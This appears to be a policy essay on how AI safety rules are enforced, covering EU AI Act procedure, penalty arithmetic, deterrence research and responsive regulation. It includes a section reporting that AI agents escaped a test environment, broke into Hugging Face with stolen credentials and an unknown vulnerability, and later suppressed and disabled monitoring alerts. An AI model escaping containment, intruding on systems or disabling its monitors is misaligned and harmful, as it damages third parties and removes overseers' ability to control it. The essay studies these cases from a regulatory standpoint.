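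A case need not include every step, since the Commission can fine a provider merely for ignoring an information request.

Suppose a software company has built the model from the running example into its own product and discovers that the biological-weapons filter fails in Portuguese. The Act gives such a company the right to complain to the AI Office. The office asks the developer for its test results and finds none in Portuguese. It then tests the model itself and finds that the filter misses 30% of dangerous requests.

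This shows that the filter is weak, but the Act doesn't require a filter. The Commission would have to show that the developer's safeguards as a whole were inadequate, and the developer might reply that it had also removed dangerous texts from the training data. The Commission would then need evidence of negligence, such as an engineer's email warning that nobody had tested the filter in Portuguese. Even with that evidence, the Commission could accept the developer's promise to repair the filter, make the promise binding and close the case.

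These steps reduce *p*, the chance that a breach ends in a penalty. The earlier example put *p* at 0.2, assuming an 80% chance of a sanction once a review has found a breach. Suppose instead that the case has an 80% chance of surviving each of the last four steps in the table. The chance of a sanction after the review is then 41%, and *p* falls to about 0.1. The fine needed to deter a $50 million gain rises from $250 million to about $488 million, or 2.4% of the developer's turnover. The EU's 3% maximum would still be enough, but only if the Commission imposed most of it.

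### The Hugging Face attack

An accident in July 2026 was the first serious test of these procedures. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The models were running as agents, programs that use a model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

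California says about 700 agents took part and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI announced the attack on July 21. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Because of these disclosures, authorities did not have to discover the incidents themselves, but they still had to find out how the agents escaped, whether OpenAI and Anthropic had been careless and which laws applied.

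Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, saying that an agent had escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to suspend evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" (quoted in The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*). A letter like this puts pressure on a company, but the company can refuse the request.

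A subpoena is harder to refuse. The one from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear on a set date with documents and answers. It defined "OpenAI" to include its affiliates, board members, officers and employees, so the company couldn't withhold a file by arguing that a subsidiary held it. The Next Web reports that six of the subpoena's sixteen requests closely followed the wording of the states' letter.

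Alabama also asked for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Such a list would help investigators find witnesses quickly, and a warning that managers ignored would be strong evidence of negligence. But employees who expect their names to reach the government may be slower to raise concerns, especially in writing. An authority could reduce this risk by asking for the warnings first, and for names only where a warning matters to the case.

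### Europe's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said on July 31 (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. The AI Office could not yet compel answers, because its powers over general-purpose models did not begin until August 2.

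The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, but sources differ on the date. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24, while the guide on Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the office, he quotes the heading of the request, and August 24 was a Monday, while August 29 was a Saturday. The later date might refer to a second batch or to the day the news spread.

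Some of the August requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. A missing summary is much easier to prove than careless testing of models, because a company has either published one or not.

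In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had left their test environments. It wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU, Bloomberg reports. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had called a meeting of the Commission's panel of scientific experts on October 9, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. She also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

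The October requests did not open formal proceedings, although Punto Informatico describes them as the start of an investigation. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The case had therefore reached the second step in the table. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will still have to prove a breach.

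### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts therefore think the Act does not apply to models still under test.

A Commission official told the outlet that the rules don't apply during testing unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this happened with Hugging Face. The testing exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase normally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned to test its agents on Hugging Face.

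The official's reading would also, oddly, mean that a developer had no duty under the Act to contain an unreleased model until containment had already failed. The Commission could punish the developer for the escape but could not have required stronger containment beforehand.

The Commission has a stronger argument when the model is already on the market. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's development as well as from its sale or use. One of the two models in OpenAI's test had been released, so the Commission could argue that OpenAI's duties for that model included the risks of testing it further. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

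This argument still leaves problems of proof. OpenAI might show that the unreleased model found the way out, or that its agents did most of the damage. The Commission would then have to persuade a court that the duties for one model extend to experiments with its successor. It would also need to show a link to the EU, because Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level" and Hugging Face is an American company, though one with many European users.

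A settlement could make European laboratories safer without answering any of these questions. If OpenAI and Anthropic promised to isolate their tests better, the Commission might close the cases, and the next developer would still not know whether the Act covered its unreleased models.

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

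The European Commission can itself find that a company broke the law and fine it, and the company may then challenge the decision. But Bonta has to convince a court before OpenAI owes anything. This is one reason he could file less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack. The complaint sets out what the state hopes to prove, and no court has yet ruled on its claims.

The suit makes two claims:

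- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

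For the first claim, California relies heavily on its allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. As IBTimes UK notes, the higher figure counts the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI could say that the undisclosed incidents were minor. The state would then need to show that the company's public statements were still likely to mislead people, for instance because OpenAI had promised strict controls and constant oversight.

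The nuisance claim depends more on what OpenAI should have expected. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI knew about that at the time, it will struggle to argue that the July attack was a surprise. If it found out only afterwards, the June incident is better evidence of poor monitoring than of ignored warnings.

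A court order to end a nuisance also makes little sense if the nuisance is over. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, isolated its test environments better and added monitoring. California responds by citing the company's later disclosures. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This helps the state argue that the danger continues, but OpenAI's openness has thereby given the state evidence against it.

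OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. If OpenAI broke the law, the fact that other companies have the same problem would not excuse it, but could affect whether its precautions were unreasonable. The objection about unequal treatment may weaken, since Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

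The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. Bonta did not need to know everything about the 80 incidents before he filed. The suit gives the state another way to get answers, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision.

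### What the state wants

California wants court orders that would stop the alleged practices, end the alleged nuisance, and require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money or property it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

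If the court found one violation for each of 80 incidents and ordered each of the two defendants to pay the full $2,500 per violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted one violation for each person a misleading statement reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A million violations by OpenAI, at the full $2,500 each, would cost it $2.5 billion.

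Making OpenAI surrender profits may add little, because the models in the test were not earning money from the attack and the state would have to estimate what OpenAI gained by testing quickly and cheaply. The court orders are probably the most valuable remedy, because they would apply to future tests and a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying them without the state having to prove a new nuisance.

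### Why not use the AI safety law?

Press accounts of the suit describe only claims under older, general laws, and IBTimes UK sets out both claims without mentioning SB 53. If OpenAI broke SB 53, that could still support the unfair competition claim, because the ban on "unlawful" business practices lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

However, SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents. The law treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. Deception by a model counts only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

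The law would help more if OpenAI had broken a promise in its published safety framework or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. California could then seek up to $1 million for each violation, 400 times the amount under the Unfair Competition Law. The court would also have a clear standard to apply, since it is easier to compare what a company promised with what it did than to weigh the social value of its experiments.

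General laws are most useful when something happens that the legislature didn't foresee. The legislators who wrote SB 53 thought about deaths and billion-dollar losses, while public nuisance law can cover any serious interference with the public's rights. But developers cannot easily tell in advance what nuisance law requires of them, because none of the past cases they could consult involved escaped AI agents.

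A nuisance case can also take many years. California counties and cities sued makers of lead paint in 2000 and settled with the last of them for $305 million in 2019. If a case against OpenAI took as long, a ruling in 2045 would be of little use to anyone designing a test environment now. But the parties can settle much sooner, and the legislature could meanwhile amend SB 53 to cover serious losses of control that injure nobody.

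### How long European cases take

The AI Act is too new for anyone to know how long its cases will take. The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the Commission also enforces it against large technology companies, using similar steps. The table shows four early Digital Services Act cases.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Result | Time from opening to result |
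|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: misleading "verified" badges, advertising records and data for researchers | December 2023 | July 2024 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| TikTok: advertising records | February 2024 | May 2025 | Binding promises, December 2025 | Over 21 months |
| AliExpress: several duties, including tracing sellers | March 2024 | None on these duties | Binding promises, June 2025 | 15 months |
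| TikTok Lite: rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | None | Binding promises, August 2024 | 3.5 months |

X received the first fine under the law. If a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 and took as long as X's, the Commission would announce a fine around the end of 2028, almost two and a half years after the attack.

The fastest case ended without a fine. TikTok Lite had offered users points they could exchange for rewards such as gift vouchers, and the Commission feared that this would make the app addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the scheme two days after proceedings opened and later promised never to bring it back in the EU. The Commission's threat to order a suspension probably helped bring this about quickly. The app was also new in Europe, and removing a rewards scheme is easier than redesigning a laboratory.

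### Is this too slow?

AI companies replace their models within months, so an order to repair one may arrive after it has left the market. A late fine still costs the company money, and the authority can increase it to account for the delay, but it cannot undo any harm done while a dangerous model was available for two years without a working filter.

The usual reply is that a court may annul a hasty decision. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market power. EU judges annulled the fine in 2022, partly because of flaws in the Commission's economic analysis, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. After the annulment, the Commission imposed a smaller fine for conduct that the judges still considered illegal. Losing the first AI Act case like this would be especially damaging, because other developers might conclude that they could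 safely ignore the AI Office.

This justifies taking time over a fine, but not over every step. The AI Office can demand documents within weeks and test a model without proving a breach. It could also publish its view on whether the Act covers models that developers are testing, so that they would not have to wait years for a court to rule. The Commission has been too slow on that question, since companies are running such tests now.

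Another reply is that changed conduct matters more than fines. Nobody has fined OpenAI for the attack, yet it has announced safer test environments, and in September it published a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", as quoted by Reuters. However, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to investigators, because OpenAI had other reasons to prevent another attack, including the damage its agents did to its own systems.

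Making a developer change its conduct also does little to deter others if it keeps what it gained. In the running example, the developer gained $500 million by releasing a model three months early without the filter. If the Commission then closes the case in return for a promise to install the filter, the developer pays $50 million for the filter and keeps $450 million, and its rivals will notice. Accepting a promise without a fine is therefore sensible when the breach earned little or the law was unclear, as it may be for models under test. When a developer knowingly broke a clear rule for profit, the Commission should require the repair at once and still pursue a fine.

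## How developers react to rules, rewards and penalties

An authority catches only some breaches, so much of a rule's effect depends on what developers do when nobody is checking. Baum argues that people's reactions can make a measure succeed with little enforcement, as with laws on dog mess, or make it backfire, as with a ban on flag burning.

Some evidence supports the first example. *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (Cooter, 2000) reports that pavements in Berkeley, California, became much cleaner after the town required owners to clean up after their dogs, even though officials never issued a citation. Residents complained more to inconsiderate owners, and owners changed their habits. But the paper gives no measurements and doesn't compare Berkeley with a town without such a law.

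The flag example is weaker, since Baum writes only that people "sometimes" believe a ban would backfire by turning flag burning into a protest. When a federal ban took effect in October 1989, protesters did burn flags in Seattle and at the US Capitol within days, and the Supreme Court struck the law down the next year. The ban provoked some burnings, though that doesn't show it raised the total.

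Both examples are imperfect analogies for AI. Cleaning up after a dog takes a minute and the neighbours can see who does it, whereas the biological-weapons filter costs $50 million and much safety work can't be seen from outside the company. A company that leaves out a filter also usually hopes nobody will notice, unlike a flag burner, who wants an audience.

### When money weakens a motive

Crowding out occurs when attaching a reward or penalty to an activity weakens a person's own motive to do it. The psychologist Edward Deci tested the idea in three experiments published in 1971, which Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico describe in *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019).

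In the first experiment, 24 people worked on block puzzles in three sessions. Deci paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session, then told them the money had run out. During an eight-minute break in the first and last sessions, an observer secretly timed how long people kept working on the puzzles when they could have read magazines. The paid group spent much less time on the puzzles in the last session than in the first, while the unpaid group's time did not fall by as much.

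The second experiment involved two teams of four headline writers at a student newspaper. One team received 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, the team that had never been paid continued to get faster, while the other hardly improved. In the third experiment, Deci returned to the puzzles but used praise instead of money, and found no loss of interest.

These results are shaky. Ryan and colleagues, who work on the theory developed from them, admit that the samples were very small and the first result was only marginally significant.

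Better evidence came later, when Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. Rewards reduced people's later interest in a task by 0.40 standard deviations when given for doing it, 0.36 for finishing it and 0.28 for doing it well. A drop of 0.40 means the typical rewarded person showed less interest than about 66% of unrewarded people. Praise and unexpected rewards generally did not reduce interest.

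A 1994 review by Cameron and Pierce found that rewards did minimal harm to intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) called that review seriously flawed in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, though they were defending their own theory.

Deci didn't dispute that payment works while it continues. His experiments measured what people did after they stopped being paid for a task they already enjoyed. A subsidy for filters could therefore work for as long as the government paid it. The danger would come after it ended, or in safety work it didn't cover.

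### A fine that increased lateness

In the best-known field study, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a penalty failed while it was still in force. The study examined parents who collected their children late from day care, which forced a teacher to stay behind. Six of the ten private centres studied in Haifa, Israel, introduced a fine (Fines and Fees Justice Center, *A Fine Is A Price*).

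After four weeks of observation, the six centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) for being more than ten minutes late. According to a summary by the consultancy Zviran, parents were late about eight times a week per centre before the fine and about twice as often by the end of the fine period. When the centres dropped the fine in the 17th week, lateness did not return to its old level.

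Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Or they may have worried about what the centre would do if they were late too often, until they learned that it would charge them $3.

The second explanation doesn't depend on feelings, so it could easily apply to a company. Before a law exists, a developer that skips a safeguard might see a risk of lawsuits, public anger and a harsh new statute. A law with a maximum penalty of $1 million may lead it to think the risk is smaller.

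### Would the same thing happen in a company?

Nobody has run the day-care study on AI companies, but the inequality used earlier shows when crowding out would matter. With no subsidy, and with an expected penalty *pF* in place of the charge, a developer installs a safeguard that costs *c* and is worth *w* to it when

*w* + *pF* > *c*.

Crowding out can reduce *w* to zero but no lower, so a developer will install the safeguard if the expected penalty exceeds the cost, even if the penalty has destroyed every better motive. Small penalties are riskier, such as California's $1 million maximum, which has an expected cost of $200,000 at *p* = 0.2. A developer that valued the $50 million filter at $55 million would install it without a penalty, but not if the penalty reduced that value by more than $5.2 million.

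A backlash of the flag-burning kind is different because it can make *w* negative. A company that sells "uncensored" models might win customers by defying the rule. If defiance were worth $30 million, the expected penalty would have to exceed $80 million to deter it.

Companies probably have weaker moral motives for a fine to undermine than individuals do, because competition already pushes them to think about money. The parents fined in Haifa also paid personally, whereas an engineer who does safety work may never hear about a fine that the company's finance department pays.

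However, AI companies depend on researchers who can easily find other jobs, and some of these researchers work on safety because they care about it. Suppose managers respond to a new rule by giving lawyers the final say on safety. Engineers who used to look for any danger might then look only for those the rule mentions. The company would do less voluntary safety work, even though nobody had offered the engineers money or threatened them with a fine. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about organisations that the puzzle experiments don't test.

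### When a law strengthens a norm

A law can also make people more willing to do what it requires. In *On the Expressive Function of Law*, Sunstein (1996) describes how law can "make statements" that change social norms, rather than control behaviour directly. He adds that lawmakers should not enact a law that makes a noble statement if its consequences would be bad.

Cooter shows how a law could change behavior without punishing anyone. People differ in how much they will sacrifice to obey a norm, and disobeying often becomes more unpleasant as more people obey, because it draws more complaints. In his example, obedience falls to zero if fewer than 20% of people obey, but rises to 50% and stays there if more than 20% do. A law that convinces everyone that 30% will obey can therefore move a town from zero to 50% obedience.

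In this model, adding a penalty lowers the tipping point from 20% to about 15% and raises the stable level from 50% to about 65%. If 20 AI developers behaved like this, a law without a penalty would have to lead them to expect that at least four would install the filter, and ten would eventually do so. With a penalty, they would need to expect only three to install it, and 13 eventually would.

The model depends on people noticing who disobeys. Customers, journalists and job applicants could put pressure on a developer whose AI system lacked a filter, but not on one that had hidden a bad test result.

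The announcement must also be believable. Cooter reports that smoking almost vanished from American airports once signs prohibited it, while people in France often ignored similar bans. He thinks the French had probably absorbed the norm less fully. Governments can't easily fix that, because officials don't know citizens well enough to reward good character. Cooter's related article *Do Good Laws Make Good Citizens?* concludes that the state can express values and deter wrongdoing more easily than it can make people internalise values. Colleagues have more influence than the state, so a law might do most good in an AI company by giving a worried engineer something to cite in a meeting.

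The evidence for this effect was thin for many years, partly because researchers struggled to measure norms. Lane et al. (2023) measured them by asking about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China to judge acts on either side of a legal limit. They found that the law affects what people consider acceptable. Their subjects were ordinary people judging familiar acts, so AI companies might respond differently.

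Some scholars doubt that law works in this way without coercion. Nadler (2017) describes a dispute between Richard McAdams, who treats coordination and information as separate from sanctions, and Frederick Schauer, who thinks nearly all of law's influence beyond deterrence involves some coercion. On Schauer's view, a dog owner who fears an angry neighbour is responding to a threat. Nadler considers this idea of coercion too broad. But if Schauer is right about the dog owner, a law that officials don't enforce still needs someone else to enforce it.

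Lateness fell in a French city that fined late parents, which may help explain why Berkeley's law worked and Haifa's fine did not. The city had consulted parents, explained the trouble lateness caused staff, and set charges that rose with the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort. It is unclear which of these measures reduced lateness, but together they made it hard to see the fine as a cheap babysitting fee. A government that penalises missing filters should likewise explain the danger and avoid setting a price that a large developer would happily pay.

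### Ways to get round a rule

Companies can also respond strategically, by avoiding the burden of an existing law or by getting the law changed. AI developers have done both. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) borrows this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu.

A developer that writes its own safety framework can also argue about what the framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The company benefited from this ambiguity, whether or not its interpretation was right.

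**Withholding products.** Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta had blamed an "unpredictable" European regulatory environment for a similar decision in 2024.

If a company withdraws a product that is too dangerous to sell under a sensible rule, the rule has worked, and the company hasn't evaded it. But withdrawing a model from Europe gives people there little protection against biological weapons, because an attacker could use the model elsewhere. A company can also persuade a government to weaken its rules by threatening to leave, particularly if local businesses want the product.

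Suppose the filter costs each of ten developers $50 million per model, and each releases one model a year. Over five years, the rule would cost them $2.5 billion. A $100 million lobbying campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of immediate repeal by more than four percentage points.

Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It favours national rules over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. A single national law could be better than 50 state laws, but one that overrides them and requires less would free developers from duties they already have.

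Efforts to override state laws have had mixed results. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Developers can use safety claims to resist oversight. Yew and Judge note that Google told EU officials that developers should prioritize privacy-protecting technologies, and that this would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets. Similarly, a developer might encrypt users' conversations so not even its staff could read them. This would protect users, but it would also prevent inspectors from counting how often the filter failed in practice.

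Yew and Judge do not claim that such protections are useless or insincere. A regulator can accept the encryption and look for another way to check the filter, such as testing it through the regulator's own accounts. A developer that cares about privacy should not object to those tests. If the developer does object, the regulator has more reason to be suspicious.

### Developers that support rules, and a government that opposes them

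Some developers have supported regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it. A year earlier, the company had been less enthusiastic about SB 1047, a stricter bill that he vetoed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the immature science of testing models "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" (quoted in Yew and Judge).

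They treat such arguments as a way for companies to steer governments towards voluntary standards. That is possible, but after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it later endorsed SB 53, a binding law. This record is consistent with wanting regulation but preferring rules that leave it more freedom. SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did, so its endorsement is weak evidence of how it would react to a rule that cost it $500 million.

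A developer may not need to resist a rule if its government does. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported in July 2026. The US had already barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country in December 2025.

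Neither dispute concerned the AI Act, but the Commission also enforces the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and most of the leading developers are American. If a $600 million fine would lead to tariffs that cost European exporters $5 billion, the Commission might accept a promise from the developer instead. That would lower the probability of a sanction even if inspectors found every breach. The pressure has not stopped the Commission from questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

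### Responsive regulation

Harsh treatment by a regulator may alienate a developer that wants to comply, while lenient treatment encourages others to cheat. To deal with both problems, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator begin with persuasion and become tougher only if that fails.

They picture the possible responses as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base because it should settle most cases. The levels above it are, in order, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves back down when the company improves. It should rarely need the harshest penalties, but companies must believe it would use them, because that threat makes them take a polite request seriously.

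Suppose an update has weakened the biological-weapons filter, and repairing it would cost $5 million. An official discovers the problem and calls the developer.

A willing developer didn't know about the problem and repairs the filter within a week. A fine would achieve little more, and might make the developer's engineers less open with the official next time.

A calculating developer repairs the filter only if delay would cost more than the repair. A warning letter backed by a fairly small fine can ensure that it does. On the earlier figures, finding the fault has raised the chance of a sanction from 0.2 to 0.8, so a fine of $6.25 million for ignoring the letter is enough, compared with the $25 million needed to deter the original breach.

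A defiant developer rejects the rule or benefits from being seen to break it. It may pay fines rather than give up its principles, so the regulator has to stop the conduct with a court order or a market ban. These measures come too late if the developer has already published the model's weights.

The official doesn't need to know in advance whether a developer is willing or calculating, because the developer's response helps to reveal this. But a calculating developer can imitate a willing one by apologising and repairing the filter each time. If every first breach brings only a phone call, it can also save money by breaking each rule until someone notices. The regulator should therefore be lenient only with honest mistakes, keep a record of them, and take back what a company gained from a deliberate breach.

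Some evidence suggests that a regulator's manner affects compliance. In Makkai and Braithwaite's (1994) study of Australian nursing home inspections, compliance improved when inspectors clearly disapproved of failures but treated managers with respect. It got worse when inspectors humiliated managers or were merely tolerant. These findings may not carry over to AI developers, because a nursing home gets many inspections and can usually correct a fault before it causes a disaster.

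### When persuasion comes too late

Escalating penalties after a warning may come too late, because an AI developer's first serious breach could be catastrophic. If ten developers each left out the filter until they received a warning, and each omission carried the full 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion attack, the expected harm would be about $1 billion.

This is a strong objection to starting every case with persuasion, but a regulator can enforce some duties strictly from the start. Braithwaite himself later treated starting at the base of the pyramid as a presumption that a regulator may override. As the table shows, immediate strict enforcement best suits clear duties whose breach could do irreversible damage.

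| Duty | Could the developer put a breach right? | First response |
|---|---|---|
| File a yearly contact form | Yes, by filing it late | A reminder |
| Explain a risk assessment clearly | Usually, by rewriting it | A discussion and a deadline |
| Install the filter before release | Not if an attacker has already used the model | Stop the release |
| Test a model before publishing its weights | No, because others will have copies | Stop the release |
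| Tell inspectors the truth | Only partly, because they may have relied on the lie | A penalty |

A regulator can enforce rules strictly without punishing developers immediately. It can stop a release and still treat the developer as honest while they discuss what went wrong. The delay alone may seriously harm the developer, so the regulator needs clear tests and enough staff to apply them quickly.

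The EU's AI Office has so far leaned towards persuasion. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it intended to continue a "constructive dialogue" with developers. In a letter, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The office then had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, and Touzet wanted them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

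That is sensible if the office also keeps its list of strict duties short. If it stopped a release over every late form, developers would have more reason to hide small problems, and its staff would have less time to look for a missing filter.
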